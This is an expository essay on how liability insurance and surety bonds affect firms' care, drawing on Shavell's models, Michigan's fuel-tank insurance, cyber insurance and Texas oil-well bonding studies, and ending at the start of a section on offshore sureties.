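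Insurance can make a client less careful in two ways. The first is ordinary moral hazard. A person with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 and buys $80,000 of cover has only $20,000 to lose instead of $100,000. The second arises when the liability would ruin him with or without insurance. If the same person could owe $1 million and has $500,000 of cover, an accident would still take everything he has. But if he has paid $30,000 for the policy, he has only $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000, so he takes a little less care.

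The table applies this to the five people in the earlier example, with a requirement of $500,000 in cover and assets.

| Assets | Chance of an accident with no rule | Premium if the insurer sees care | Chance of an accident | Premium if the insurer cannot see care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $982 | 0.2% | About $54,000, which he cannot pay | Excluded |
| $50,000 | 2% | $902 | 0.2% | $12,242 | 2.65% |
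| $100,000 | 1% | $802 | 0.2% | $4,220 | 1.04% |
| $500,000 | 0.2% | None needed | 0.2% | None needed | 0.2% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | None needed | 0.1% | None needed | 0.1% |

If the insurer can observe how careful each person is, all five can take part, and the average chance of an accident falls from 2.66% to 0.18%. This is deterrence, since nobody has to leave. If the insurer can't observe care, the average falls to 1.00%, but only because the poorest person leaves. The average for the other four rises from 0.83% to 1.00%, so insurance without observation sorts people by capital and makes some of those who remain more likely to cause an accident.

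It may still be worth having because it raises the price of taking part. The person with $50,000 used to bear an expected cost of $2,609 and now bears about $14,600. If he would gain only $10,000 from the activity, he will stay out, which is the right outcome because his taking part would cost society more than $20,000.

Shavell's Proposition 5 is that when insurers can't see care, either an asset requirement or an insurance requirement may be better. He proves it with two examples, given here in thousands of dollars. In one, an accident has a 10% chance of happening however careful people are and causes harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people gain 5 from the activity and one-third gain 15, so only the second group should take part. To keep the low-gain people out, an asset requirement has to exclude everyone with less than 50, because anyone below that level has an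 expected liability under 5. If the state instead requires cover and assets totalling 100, anyone who owns less than 100 faces a total expected cost of 10. The low-gain people then stay out, and high-gain people with assets between 10 and 50 can take part. Insurance does better in this example because care can't reduce the risk.

In the other example, taking care costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. The harm is again 100. People own either 20 or 50 and gain either 5 or 13. With an asset requirement of 50, only those who own 50 can take part. Taking care saves them 2.5 in expected liability (5% of 50), slightly more than it costs, so they do it. Those who gain 13 take part, and the cost to society is 12.49.

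No insurance requirement does as well. If the required cover is below about 87, people who own 20 and gain 13 buy it, take no care and cause an expected harm of 15. A higher requirement prices them out, but it also forces people who own 50 to buy cover. Those people pay a premium of at least 3.66, which leaves them less than 46.34 to lose. Taking care then saves them less than 2.32, so they stop doing it.

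An insurer that can't watch its client can still make him more careful by leaving him with part of the loss. Shavell gives an example in an earlier paper, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). A $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A fully insured client doesn't take it and pays a premium of $10,000. If he buys only $60,000 of cover, he bears the other $40,000 himself, so the precaution cuts his expected loss by $1,200 and he takes it. His premium is then 7% of $60,000, or $4,200.

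This works only for a client who has money. The precaution is worth $1,000 to him only if he stands to lose at least $33,333, and a firm with $10,000 can't lose that much, whatever the terms of its policy. So insurers most need to see how careful a client is when the client is one of the judgment-proof firms that compulsory insurance laws are meant to reach. Shavell notes that when insurers can't see care, forbidding insurance can work better, because a client who dislikes risk will be more careful without insurance.

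### Surety companies

A surety company expects its client to repay what it pays out, so a surety bond does not create ordinary moral hazard. The company's reason to watch the client depends on how much collateral it holds. If the collateral covers the bond's full face value, the company has little reason to care how the client behaves, because the client bears the whole loss, as with a cash bond.

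Suppose instead that the company issues a $500,000 bond without collateral to a client who owns $100,000. After a $500,000 breach, it recovers at most $100,000 and loses $400,000. In effect it has sold an insurance policy under which the client pays first, with everything he owns. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a breach is worth $100 to the client and $400 to the company, which therefore has a reason to offer a lower premium for safer conduct. (A bail bond company similarly has a reason to make sure that its client appears in court.)

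But a company that judges clients mainly by their balance sheets, as a lender would, does not see care and so can't reward it.

### How insurers learn about care and influence it

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can and sometimes do regulate safety better than governments. Once a client has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss it prevents, whereas a government agency does not lose money when it sets a bad standard. Insurers also compete on price, so one that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win customers.

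Insurers' most basic tool is **rating**, or setting each client's premium according to its risk. In a condensed version of the article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue note that car insurers often gave discounts of about 20% for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Workers' compensation insurers raise or lower an employer's premium according to its past claims, and they cite some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Rating leaves the choice to the client. A factory will cut its risk if the discount is worth the expense, and otherwise it can pay the higher premium.

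Pollution insurers also send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste, and they advise clients on avoiding damage. But an inspection has to save the insurer at least as much as it costs. On a policy with $1 million of cover, a $5,000 inspection must lower the yearly chance of a full claim by at least half a percentage point. Insurers of small firms will therefore tend to rely on whatever they can check cheaply.

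An insurer can refuse to cover a client altogether. Where the law makes insurance compulsory, a business that every insurer refuses must close, so insurers in effect decide who gets a license.

**Exclusions** let the insurer refuse to pay after an accident if the client broke a condition of the policy or lied on the application. This saves money because an insurer with 1,000 clients and ten claims needs to check only ten applications closely. But refusing a claim can conflict with the purpose of compulsory insurance, because the victim may be left with a claim against a client who can't pay.

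Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers are not always better regulators than governments, and that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's. They differ partly because an insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit on cover.

### The case against regulation by insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call the claim that insurers reduce harm in this way the "regulation thesis", and think its supporters overstate it. (Daniel Schwarcz is not the Steven Schwarcz who answered LoPucki.) Examples that support their view include insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risk to win market share, or helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

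Whether an insurer makes its client more careful depends on the baseline. Suppose an uninsured firm has a 2% chance of an accident. Full insurance without supervision raises the chance to 4%, and inspections and a deductible bring it down to 3%. The insurer's measures prevent a quarter of the accidents that would happen under unsupervised insurance, but an accident is still 50% more likely than if the firm were uninsured. An insurer's long list of safety measures is therefore weak evidence that insurance makes clients safer than they would be without it.

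In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout tries to identify when the net effect is positive. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks and would gain if governments relied more on insurance. He discloses this and says that the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

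Trout starts from the care a firm would take without insurance. If the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause and judged the risk correctly, liability would already make it careful enough, and insurance could only add moral hazard. Insurance can reduce harm only if something else makes the firm too careless. The firm may be judgment-proof, or its managers may be overconfident or expect a government bailout. Competition may also push it to spend too little on safety. The further the firm's care falls below the right level, the more room an insurer has to improve it.

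Whether the insurer uses that room depends on the client, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Risks that change quickly or have no history are hard to price. Rare, very large losses that could strike many clients at once are hard for an insurer to bear.

Trout expects the most benefit for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers, and much less for small risks and faulty products, where market pressure already encourages some care. This agrees with Shavell's point about customers. But insurers have the fewest past losses to learn from in catastrophes, where carelessness leaves the most room for improvement. Trout argues that a specialized insurer could overcome this problem for AI developers, though only with a carefully designed mandate. He describes his model as a simple way of organizing the concepts, and it does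 not predict how large the net effect would be in a given industry.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can make clients safer comes from gas stations. The steel fuel tanks under them corrode, and a leak can reach drinking water. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than the station will ever earn.

Since the late 1980s, US rules have required tank owners to show that they can pay for a leak. The EPA (2014) lists surety bonds, letters of credit and trust funds among the permitted guarantees, but reports that owners mainly use insurance or state funds. A state fund typically charged about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new and double-walled or rusting, and paid for the cleanup after a leak. Most of the fund's money came from a fuel tax.

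*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all set up such funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Private premiums depended heavily on the tank's age and construction. In 2004, one large insurer's listed premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a station with unprotected steel tanks from 1975, and the other two asked for $3,800 and $5,610. The same insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 for a station with new fiberglass tanks.

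These differences were large enough to change an owner's decisions. Yin and colleagues calculate that an owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier. Bringing the expense forward would cost him about $2,700. Under a state fund, he would have had that cost with no reduction in his premiums.

They then counted leaks per 100 sites per year, before and after Michigan's change.

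| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards for tanks became stricter, but the number per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. That difference is 23% of Michigan's starting rate and adds up to more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up.

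About 65% of the Michigan sites that were active in 1990 had closed by the end of 2003. Closures alone did not cause the fall, though, because the share of sites still active dropped almost equally in both states, by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Among sites that stayed open throughout, Yin and colleagues found that the leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Owners of these sites in Michigan removed 16% of their tanks, while the number in Illinois barely changed. The number of tanks over 20 years old at each site stayed level in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois.

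About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, which is deterrence. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. Michigan did not have more closures than Illinois, but its leakier sites closed sooner, which is sorting by risk. The state databases record tanks and leaks but not owners' finances, so the study can't show how many careful owners closed because they couldn't afford the new premiums.

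Michigan began with more old tanks and a higher leak rate than Illinois, so stricter federal standards might have helped it more even without private insurance. However, Michigan did more than catch up, as its rate was lower than that of Illinois in most years after 1995. Private insurance also gives owners a reason to hide leaks, since a past leak raises the premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because inspectors test the ground when an owner removes a tank, and failing to report a leak carries a penalty of $11,000 a day. Only one state in the study changed its system, so some other event in Michigan could have affected its leaks. Yin and colleagues call for repeating the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

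The largest limit on the result is its baseline, because Michigan's owners moved from heavily subsidized cover at a flat price to cover priced by risk. The study therefore shows that insurers who price risk do better than a fund that ignores it, but not that tank owners with private insurance are more careful than they would be with none. Abraham and Schwarcz's criticism depends on the second comparison. But many of these owners were close to judgment-proof, so liability alone would probably have given them little reason to replace a tank early.

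*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), a related paper with two of the same researchers, adds a practical argument for insurance. A regulator can't check every firm's maintenance but can easily check that each firm has an insurance policy.

A government fund could in principle have charged owners according to their risk or refused to cover careless ones, but officials found this hard. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that owners and state legislators tended to see payment for cleanups as an entitlement. Refusing to pay would also have left the pollution in the ground. A private insurer is freer to refuse cover, before there is anything to clean up.

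### Cyber insurance

People had similar hopes for insurance against hacking at first. After California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report thefts of personal data, victims started to sue and companies bought insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which defenses worked and to give discounts to companies that used them.

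In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff describe how cyber insurance failed to make companies more careful. They find that the market grew, but most insurers came to set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same as before.

Cyber insurers ask about security, usually in long questionnaires, and sometimes insist on particular defenses, such as a second login step. But a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses a second login step even if it has overlooked some old accounts. Few insurers test the systems themselves, which would take time and expertise. Insurers also lack good data on past attacks, because companies did not have to report most of them. Some avoid recording the details of a claim, in case people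 suing their client obtain them.

Attackers also change their methods when their targets improve their defenses, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. A sudden rise in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they raised premiums sharply. A flaw in a widely used operating system can also hit many clients at once. Insurers have therefore limited how much cover they sell, and many exclude attacks by foreign states.

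In Shavell's terms, these insurers can't observe how much care their clients take. Since many of the clients are large companies that could cover the losses from an attack themselves, this should produce ordinary moral hazard, which a large deductible can reduce. Schwarcz and Wolff rely on a history of the market and don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Their history shows that premiums gave companies little reason to improve their security, but not whether insurance made security worse or whether the defenses insurers required prevented some attacks.

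Insurers can assess the risk of a tank leak more easily than the risk of a cyberattack. A tank's age, material and number of walls are on record, and they predict leaks well. Tanks also corrode slowly, and in the early 1990s about one Michigan site in 15 leaked each year, which gave insurers plenty of data. In cyber insurance, attackers change their methods and the client's day-to-day conduct matters more, but the insurer mostly has to rely on the client's own account of that conduct.

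Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurance for AI developers to turn out like cyber insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess and most companies depend on a few suppliers. Both authors want governments to require tests and reports of harm directly. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering." According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers still can't see which AI models their clients run or whether the safeguards their clients describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and developed no way to verify such things in that time.

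## What happened when oil and gas operators had to post bonds

Oil and gas operators in Texas let us test whether a surety makes firms more careful than having none at all. That comparison was not possible with Michigan's tank owners, who had cheap cover from a state fund before they had to buy private insurance. Few Texas operators had a bond until 2002, when the state began requiring one from all of them, and the economist Judson Boomhower followed thousands of firms through the change. The fullest account is his doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). The published article is *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), with further tests in its *Online Appendix*. The dissertation and the article use somewhat different samples and dates, so their estimates differ a little.

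### How Texas introduced its bonds

The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, first asked for bonds in 1991. An operator that had complied with the rules for four years could pay $100 a year instead, which people called the "Good Guy Fee". Other operators could pay 3% of the bond's value each year. Operators chose the $100 fee in 76% of license renewals between 1992 and 2001. A law passed in June 2001 ended both options, although a fee of 12.5% remained available until 2004.

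The basic bond was $2 for each foot of well depth, or $6,600 for a well of average depth. An operator could instead post a "blanket" bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99, or $250,000 for more. In 97% of the renewals with a bond, the operator bought a surety bond or a letter of credit rather than depositing its own money.

Yearly premiums usually ran from 1% to 2.5% of a bond's face value. For a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record, they could exceed 10% to 15%, and the surety company might also require collateral. In the dissertation's example, an operator with five wells pays $330 a year if it is low-risk and $2,475 if it is high-risk. Those figures apply rates of 2% and 15% to the wells' 16,500 feet of depth without first multiplying the depth by the bond rate of $2 a foot. On a $25,000 blanket bond, the cheapest that such an operator could post, the premiums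 would be $500 and $3,750. In both calculations, the high-risk operator pays 7.5 times as much.

Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its yearly license, on the anniversary of its first application. A firm that first registered in March therefore needed a bond nine months before one that first registered in December. The renewal month has nothing to do with how careful or wealthy a firm is, and the appendix shows no significant differences in output or number of leases between firms with different renewal months. Firms still waiting to renew therefore show what the others would have done without the rule.

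### Who left

Before the rule, about 60 firms left the industry each month. The number jumped to about 120 when the rollout began, stayed high for the twelve months in which firms came up for renewal, and then fell back. Exits followed the same pattern in 1991, rising from about 40 a month to more than 100 for a year. A fall in the oil price or a recession would be unlikely to follow the same schedule twice.

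The dissertation estimates that the 2002 rule made an extra 6% of firms leave at once, on top of the 9% that would have left in a normal year. A $10 fall in the price of oil would have raised exits by only about half a percentage point. The appendix gives similar estimates of 4.5 to 6.6 points, and one of 7.5 points from comparing Texas with neighboring Louisiana.

Almost all of the extra firms that left were small. In the dissertation, exit rose by about 12 points in each of the two smallest fifths of firms and by about 5 points in each of the next two, and did not rise in the largest. Roughly seven in ten of the extra exits came from the smallest 40% of firms. An opinion piece in the *Midland Reporter-Telegram* had warned that the rule "could put thousands of honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators out of business." An extra 6% of the 5,302 producers in Texas in 2001 would be about 320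 firms.

The bond may have brought forward some closures that would have come within a few years anyway. According to the appendix, the yearly exit rate among firms already producing before 1997 was 9.2% in the year before the rollout, 14.9% during it and 5.5% in the year after, and it then stayed below 6%. The lower rate afterward fits this explanation, although rising oil prices probably also helped the surviving firms.

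Between 1996 and 2001, the firms that left had broken water-protection rules 42% more often per well than the firms that stayed. A simpler statistical method gives a difference of 38%, but its margin of error includes zero. The firms that left were also more likely to own wells that earned too little to cover the cost of plugging them. For 22% of them, the estimated cost of plugging all their wells was more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed.

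The comparison covers every firm that left in 2002, not only those the bond pushed out. About nine in fifteen would have left in an ordinary year, and firms that fail in ordinary years may also have poor records. The apparent sorting by risk may therefore be partly due to these ordinary exits.

There is also evidence that bonds sorted firms by capital. Most firms that needed a bond for the first time in 2002 had been paying the Good Guy Fee, so they had already passed the state's test of conduct. Surety companies also looked at their finances. In 2001 a fifth of producers had revenue of $33,000 or less, and a premium of $3,750 would have taken more than a tenth of that revenue. Comparing large firms with small ones cannot show how many careful firms left only because they lacked money, because small firms also caused most of the violations.

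Boomhower doubts that the rule shut out many responsible operators. Many insurers and banks sold these bonds, typical prices were only 1% to 3% of face value, and the required bonds were several thousand dollars a well or less, so a small operator that sureties trusted could get one for a few hundred dollars a year. His argument is convincing for firms with a decent balance sheet, but weaker for a careful owner with old wells and little income, whom a surety would charge more as a bad risk.

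Most wells owned by the firms that left stayed in production. Other operators took over 88% of these firms' leases, the parcels of land where a producer has the right to drill. According to the appendix, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed hands in the rollout year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Transfers were most common in the month of the owner's renewal and the two months before, as the bond came due. According to the 2019 article, most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost production stopped.

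### Whether the firms that stayed took more care

Because renewal dates were staggered, the dissertation also compares bonded firms that stayed in business with firms of similar size that were still waiting to be bonded. Once bonded, firms in the smallest fifth produced 8% less oil, and those in the next fifth produced 7% less. Larger firms' oil output and all firms' gas output did not clearly change. In the appendix, combined oil and gas output for the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% in the rollout year, but by only 1% at renewals in other years. This shows that bonds changed small firms' behavior, but not that the firms took greater care. Part of the fall came from firms giving up leases.

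Evidence on how carefully operators worked comes from violations of water-protection rules and from blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well and oil, gas or drilling fluid escapes. A bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars.

| Measure | All firms, before and after (2015) | All firms, allowing for trends (2015) | Only firms that stayed (2015) | Appendix (2019) |
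|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-rule violations | −14% per well | −19% per well | −16% per well | −22% to −24% per lease |
| Blowouts | −44% | −67% | −62% | −69%, or −51% compared with Louisiana |
| Share of leaving firms that abandoned wells | −56% | −51% | Does not apply | −65% in abandoned wells per lease |

Among firms that stayed, violations fell by 16% after the rule, almost as much as the 19% for all firms. The departure of careless firms cannot explain the 16% drop, because it compares the same firms before and after the rule. Most of the improvement in violations therefore seems to have come from changed conduct.

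The accident estimates are still much weaker than the ones for exit. Several hundred firms renewed their licenses each month, enough to compare one month's exits with the next, but the state's list has only 533 blowouts from 1990 to early 2014, or fewer than two a month. Boomhower therefore compared about five years before June 2001 with five years after it, and anything else that changed in Texas over that decade could have affected the result. He checked every other rule the Commission introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found that they were mainly procedural. He also found no sudden drop in blowouts in Louisiana.

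The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. In the dissertation's data, violations may have been declining gradually anyway. But a chart reproduced in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the published paper, shows that violations by small drillers fell noticeably after the law passed, while those by large drillers hardly changed. A general trend toward cleaner drilling should have affected both groups. The small drillers' improvement still combines the departure of the worst firms with better conduct by the rest.

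The estimated fall in blowouts is too large for the bond to explain alone. In the years before the rule, the small firms that together produced 20% of the state's oil and gas had about 40% of the blowouts. Preventing all of those would have cut the total by about 40%, but the estimated falls are between 44% and 69%. Blowouts by large producers must have fallen too, even though the bond did not change those firms' output or make them leave. The drop also began around the time the law passed in mid-2001, at least half a year before any firm needed a bond. Boomhower suggests that firms were cleaning up their records early to get lower premiums, which is possible for small operators but would not explain a change among large ones.

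The 62% fall for firms that stayed also depends on knowing which firm was responsible for each blowout, but half of the state's records had no permit number to identify the operator. The 2019 article therefore counts blowouts for the whole state and cannot separate firms that stayed from firms that left.

It is also unclear how a $25,000 bond could make an operator more careful about a $10 million accident. The most plausible explanation is that a small operator with a bad year could face a higher premium or a demand for collateral at its next yearly renewal, and would lose its license without a bond. Losing the license would cost the operator more than losing the bond, but the studies have no data on what the surety companies asked their clients to do.

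### Abandoned wells and unpaid fines

Texas introduced the universal bond mainly because of "orphan" wells, which are unplugged and have no operator left to pay for plugging them. Unless a well that has stopped producing is filled with cement to below the level of the groundwater, oil or salt water can rise through it and contaminate drinking water. Orphan wells caused 17% of the groundwater contamination that Texas traced to oil and gas between 1983 and 2008.

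Before the rule, 7.8% of firms that left the industry left at least one such well behind. That share fell by roughly half afterwards. In the appendix, the number of wells abandoned by departing firms fell sharply, from about 16 a month to about 3. The timing fits the bond requirement well, because the drop came once departing firms had been through a renewal and had a surety.

The list Boomhower used could distort the size of the fall, because it included only orphan wells that Texas had not yet plugged by March 2014. Texas had had more time to plug older wells, which would make the fall look smaller than it was. If it used bond money to plug newer wells faster, the fall would look larger. The firms that left after 2002 could also distort it, because they had already passed a surety's inspection of their finances and were probably a better group than those that left earlier. Sorting and deterrence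 are hard to separate here, because a firm can abandon its wells only once.

The fall in orphan wells benefited the public whether the bonds deterred misconduct or only sorted operators by capital. The appendix estimates the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater, but notes that the figure rests on many strong assumptions. If there were 13 fewer orphan wells a month, the benefit would be about $19 million a year.

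Fines had not prevented this. In 2001 and 2002 the state assessed $5.18 million in penalties for violations of oil and gas rules and collected $1.73 million. It failed to collect the other two-thirds or so, usually because the company had gone out of business and had no assets. The bond gave the state a solvent company to collect from. It also required operators to prevent water pollution in general, so the state could claim on it for more than unplugged wells.

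### North Dakota and Pennsylvania

Ten years later, in April 2012, North Dakota raised its bond for a well from $20,000 to $50,000, while Montana kept its requirement at $10,000 for a single deep well. The same oil-bearing rock lies under both states, and Congress drew the border without regard to oil when it created the Idaho Territory in 1863. Lange and Redlinger (2018), in *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development*, compared drilling, production and exit in the oil country on either side of the border.

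They found no change in the pace of drilling within 20 or 30 miles of the border. Total production did not fall either, but the smallest quarter of firms produced less, mainly because some of them left, while the largest quarter produced more. The smallest quarter had only seven operators within 10 miles of the border in North Dakota. Together they pumped about 70 barrels a day, compared with almost 32,000 for the largest quarter, so losing all of them would barely have changed the total. With so few firms, the estimate of how many left is also uncertain, and "leaving" means only that a firm stopped producing in that strip.

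The main difficulty is that North Dakota changed several rules on the same day. It banned most open pits for drilling waste, after some had overflowed in the 2011 floods. It also set standards for hydraulic fracturing, which pumps water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil, and required companies to disclose the chemicals they used. Montana had adopted similar fracturing and disclosure rules a few months earlier, so the comparison between the two states controls for those rules but not for the waste rules.

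The drilling-waste rules were probably a larger burden than the higher bond. Together they added as much as $400,000 to the cost of a well, or about 5% of the typical $7 million to $8 million. Lange and Redlinger report that annual premiums were 1% to 5% of a bond's face value, and up to 20% for relatively small firms. An extra $30,000 of bond would therefore cost most firms $300 to $1,500 a year, and relatively small ones up to $6,000. A small operator that quit in 2012 more likely did so because of the waste rules than the bond, unless a surety demanded heavy collateral.

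Lange and Redlinger suggest that large operators may have gained from the change. After drilling, a well's owner hires a specialist crew to fracture the rock. With fewer small customers in the market, large operators may have been able to push down the price of this work by buying less of it. Consistent with this, North Dakota wells took three weeks longer to start producing after drilling ended, relative to Montana. The delay is only indirect evidence of bargaining power, and a busy market for crews could also cause it. The possibility still matters for judging any surety, because established firms may support a costly requirement if it removes smaller competitors.

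Spills and other incidents fell after the North Dakota rules, but Lange and Redlinger had well-level incident data only for that state, so they could not check whether incidents also fell in Montana.

The result for drilling was different in Pennsylvania. Lange and Redlinger report that Kim and Oliver (2017) studied changes to the rules for natural gas wells there, including higher bonds, and found that the higher bonds reduced shale gas drilling. They suggest the results differ because oil can leave a site by pipeline, truck or rail, whereas gas needs a pipeline, so gas producers face more congestion. Less drilling means fewer new hazards, but it does not show that the remaining drillers became more careful. Some of the wells that were not drilled may also have been worth drilling.

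### Bonds smaller than the cleanup bill

The Texas blanket bonds covered the whole cost of plugging only for the smallest operators. The table uses wells of average depth and the Commission's estimate that plugging costs $2 a foot.

| Wells | Cost of plugging them all | Cheapest bond | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $19,800 | $19,800 | 100% |
| 10 | $66,000 | $25,000 | 38% |
| 50 | $330,000 | $50,000 | 15% |
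| 99 | $653,400 | $50,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | $6.6 million | $250,000 | 4% |

A bond that covers a low share of plugging costs weakens the incentive to plug wells more than it may seem. If the operator with 50 wells walks away, its surety pays the state $50,000 and tries to recover the money from the operator. If the operator first spends $277,200 to plug 42 of the wells, the remaining eight would still cost $52,800 to plug, so the surety still pays the full $50,000. Only plugging the last eight reduces what the operator owes the surety. With a $330,000 bond, every well it plugged would reduce that debt by $6,600.

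This may explain why small firms responded most in Texas, since their bonds came closest to the cost of the job. A bond that covers plugging may not be enough if the ground also needs cleaning. According to one of the appendix's sources, Texas paid about $5,600 on average to plug a well, but about $23,000 when it also restored the site. Plugging also costs the state more than it would cost the operator, because state contractors rarely know what they will find in the well.

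Boomhower concluded in 2015 that other states should raise their bonds at least to the Texas level, and that somewhat higher bonds would probably bring further benefits. He noted that the Texas data could not show the effects of bonds larger than those he observed. His evidence therefore supports moving from almost no bond to a small one, but it is much less informative about bonds that cover the whole cost of cleanup, which would tie up more collateral and exclude more firms.

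Current minimums still leave large gaps. The next table shows the lowest bond that an operator with 50 wells could post under recent rules, unless the regulator asked for more.

| Rule | Minimum bond | Per well | Cost of plugging one well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land, 2024 rule | $500,000 per state | $10,000 | $71,000 on average |
| Federal land, 2026 proposal | $25,000 per state | $500 | $71,000 on average |
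| New Mexico trust land, before September 2026 | $10,000 to $25,000 | $200 to $500 | At least $100,000 |
| New Mexico trust land, since September 2026 | $150,000 | $3,000 | At least $100,000 |

The federal cost is the Bureau of Land Management's average, which includes restoring the surface, but costs vary greatly between states. According to KUNC's *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (2026), Colorado estimates about $92,000 to plug a well and clean up its site, while Wyoming estimates $5,000 to $7,000 to plug one. Utah spent $5.8 million on 154 wells, or about $38,000 each. A federal bond of $10,000 a well would pay for plugging in Wyoming but cover only a ninth of the cost in Colorado, so a single national minimum will be too high in some places and too low in others.

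New Mexico's new rule ties bond amounts partly to conduct by allowing the State Land Office to raise bonds above the minimum for operators with a record of neglecting spills or breaking other rules. Industry groups argue that the office lacks the authority to raise bonds at all, and on the day the office finalized the rule, it asked a state court to confirm its authority, KANW reported.

### The federal rules of 2024

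The Biden administration raised federal bond requirements on land and offshore in 2024, and the Trump administration has been trying to reverse both increases. A proposal to restore the old onshore minimums appeared in the Federal Register in June 2026. The Interior Department's *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules* announced a 60-day comment period and described the $25,000 bond as an interim standard while the department gathers views on a fair long-term approach. No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the higher minimums remain in the regulations.

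The offshore rules work differently because removing a platform costs far more than plugging a well on land. Operators in federal waters post a base bond of a fixed amount. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the offshore regulator, can then demand "supplemental financial assurance" if it doubts that the operator will be able to pay for removal. (The Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus in July 2026, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.)

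The 2024 rule changed how the Bureau decides who must pay this extra amount. According to Bracewell's *BOEM Proposes To Loosen Supplemental Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026), the Bureau had previously considered five factors, including the operator's record of legal compliance. The new rule reduced them to two, the operator's credit rating and the value of its proven oil reserves. This made decisions simpler and more predictable but removed conduct from the test. Two operators with the same rating and reserves would face the same demand even if one had a far worse compliance record, so the rule was designed to sort by capital.

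The rule would have required about $6.9 billion in extra security, including roughly $6 billion from small businesses, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). Removing all active offshore facilities would cost between $35 billion and $41 billion.

The government never fully enforced the rule. States and industry groups challenged it in federal court in Louisiana, and that case is on hold. In May 2025 the Interior Department said it would revise the rule, and it published a proposal in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry* (2026), the proposal would cut the required security by $6.2 billion, or about 90% of what the 2024 rule would have added. It would lower the credit rating that exempts an operator to the third-highest speculative grade. The Bureau would also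 base its demands on a cost estimate with a 50% chance of being enough, compared with 70% under the 2024 rule. Comments closed on May 8, and no final rule appears to have followed.

The most important change in the proposal is that a buyer may not need to post extra security if an earlier owner of the lease is financially strong. A company that sells an old platform remains liable for removing what was there while it owned the lease. The public is therefore protected for as long as the former owner can pay, but the buyer has no more of its own money at stake than before. The former owner has a reason to correct this by demanding a bond from the buyer in the sale contract, and the proposal explicitly allows bonds that name more than one beneficiary.

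The Bureau argues that asking the buyer for security as well is an unnecessary burden, but the GAO warned in 2024 that the Bureau should require more bonding and fix known weaknesses in its program.

### W&T Offshore and its sureties

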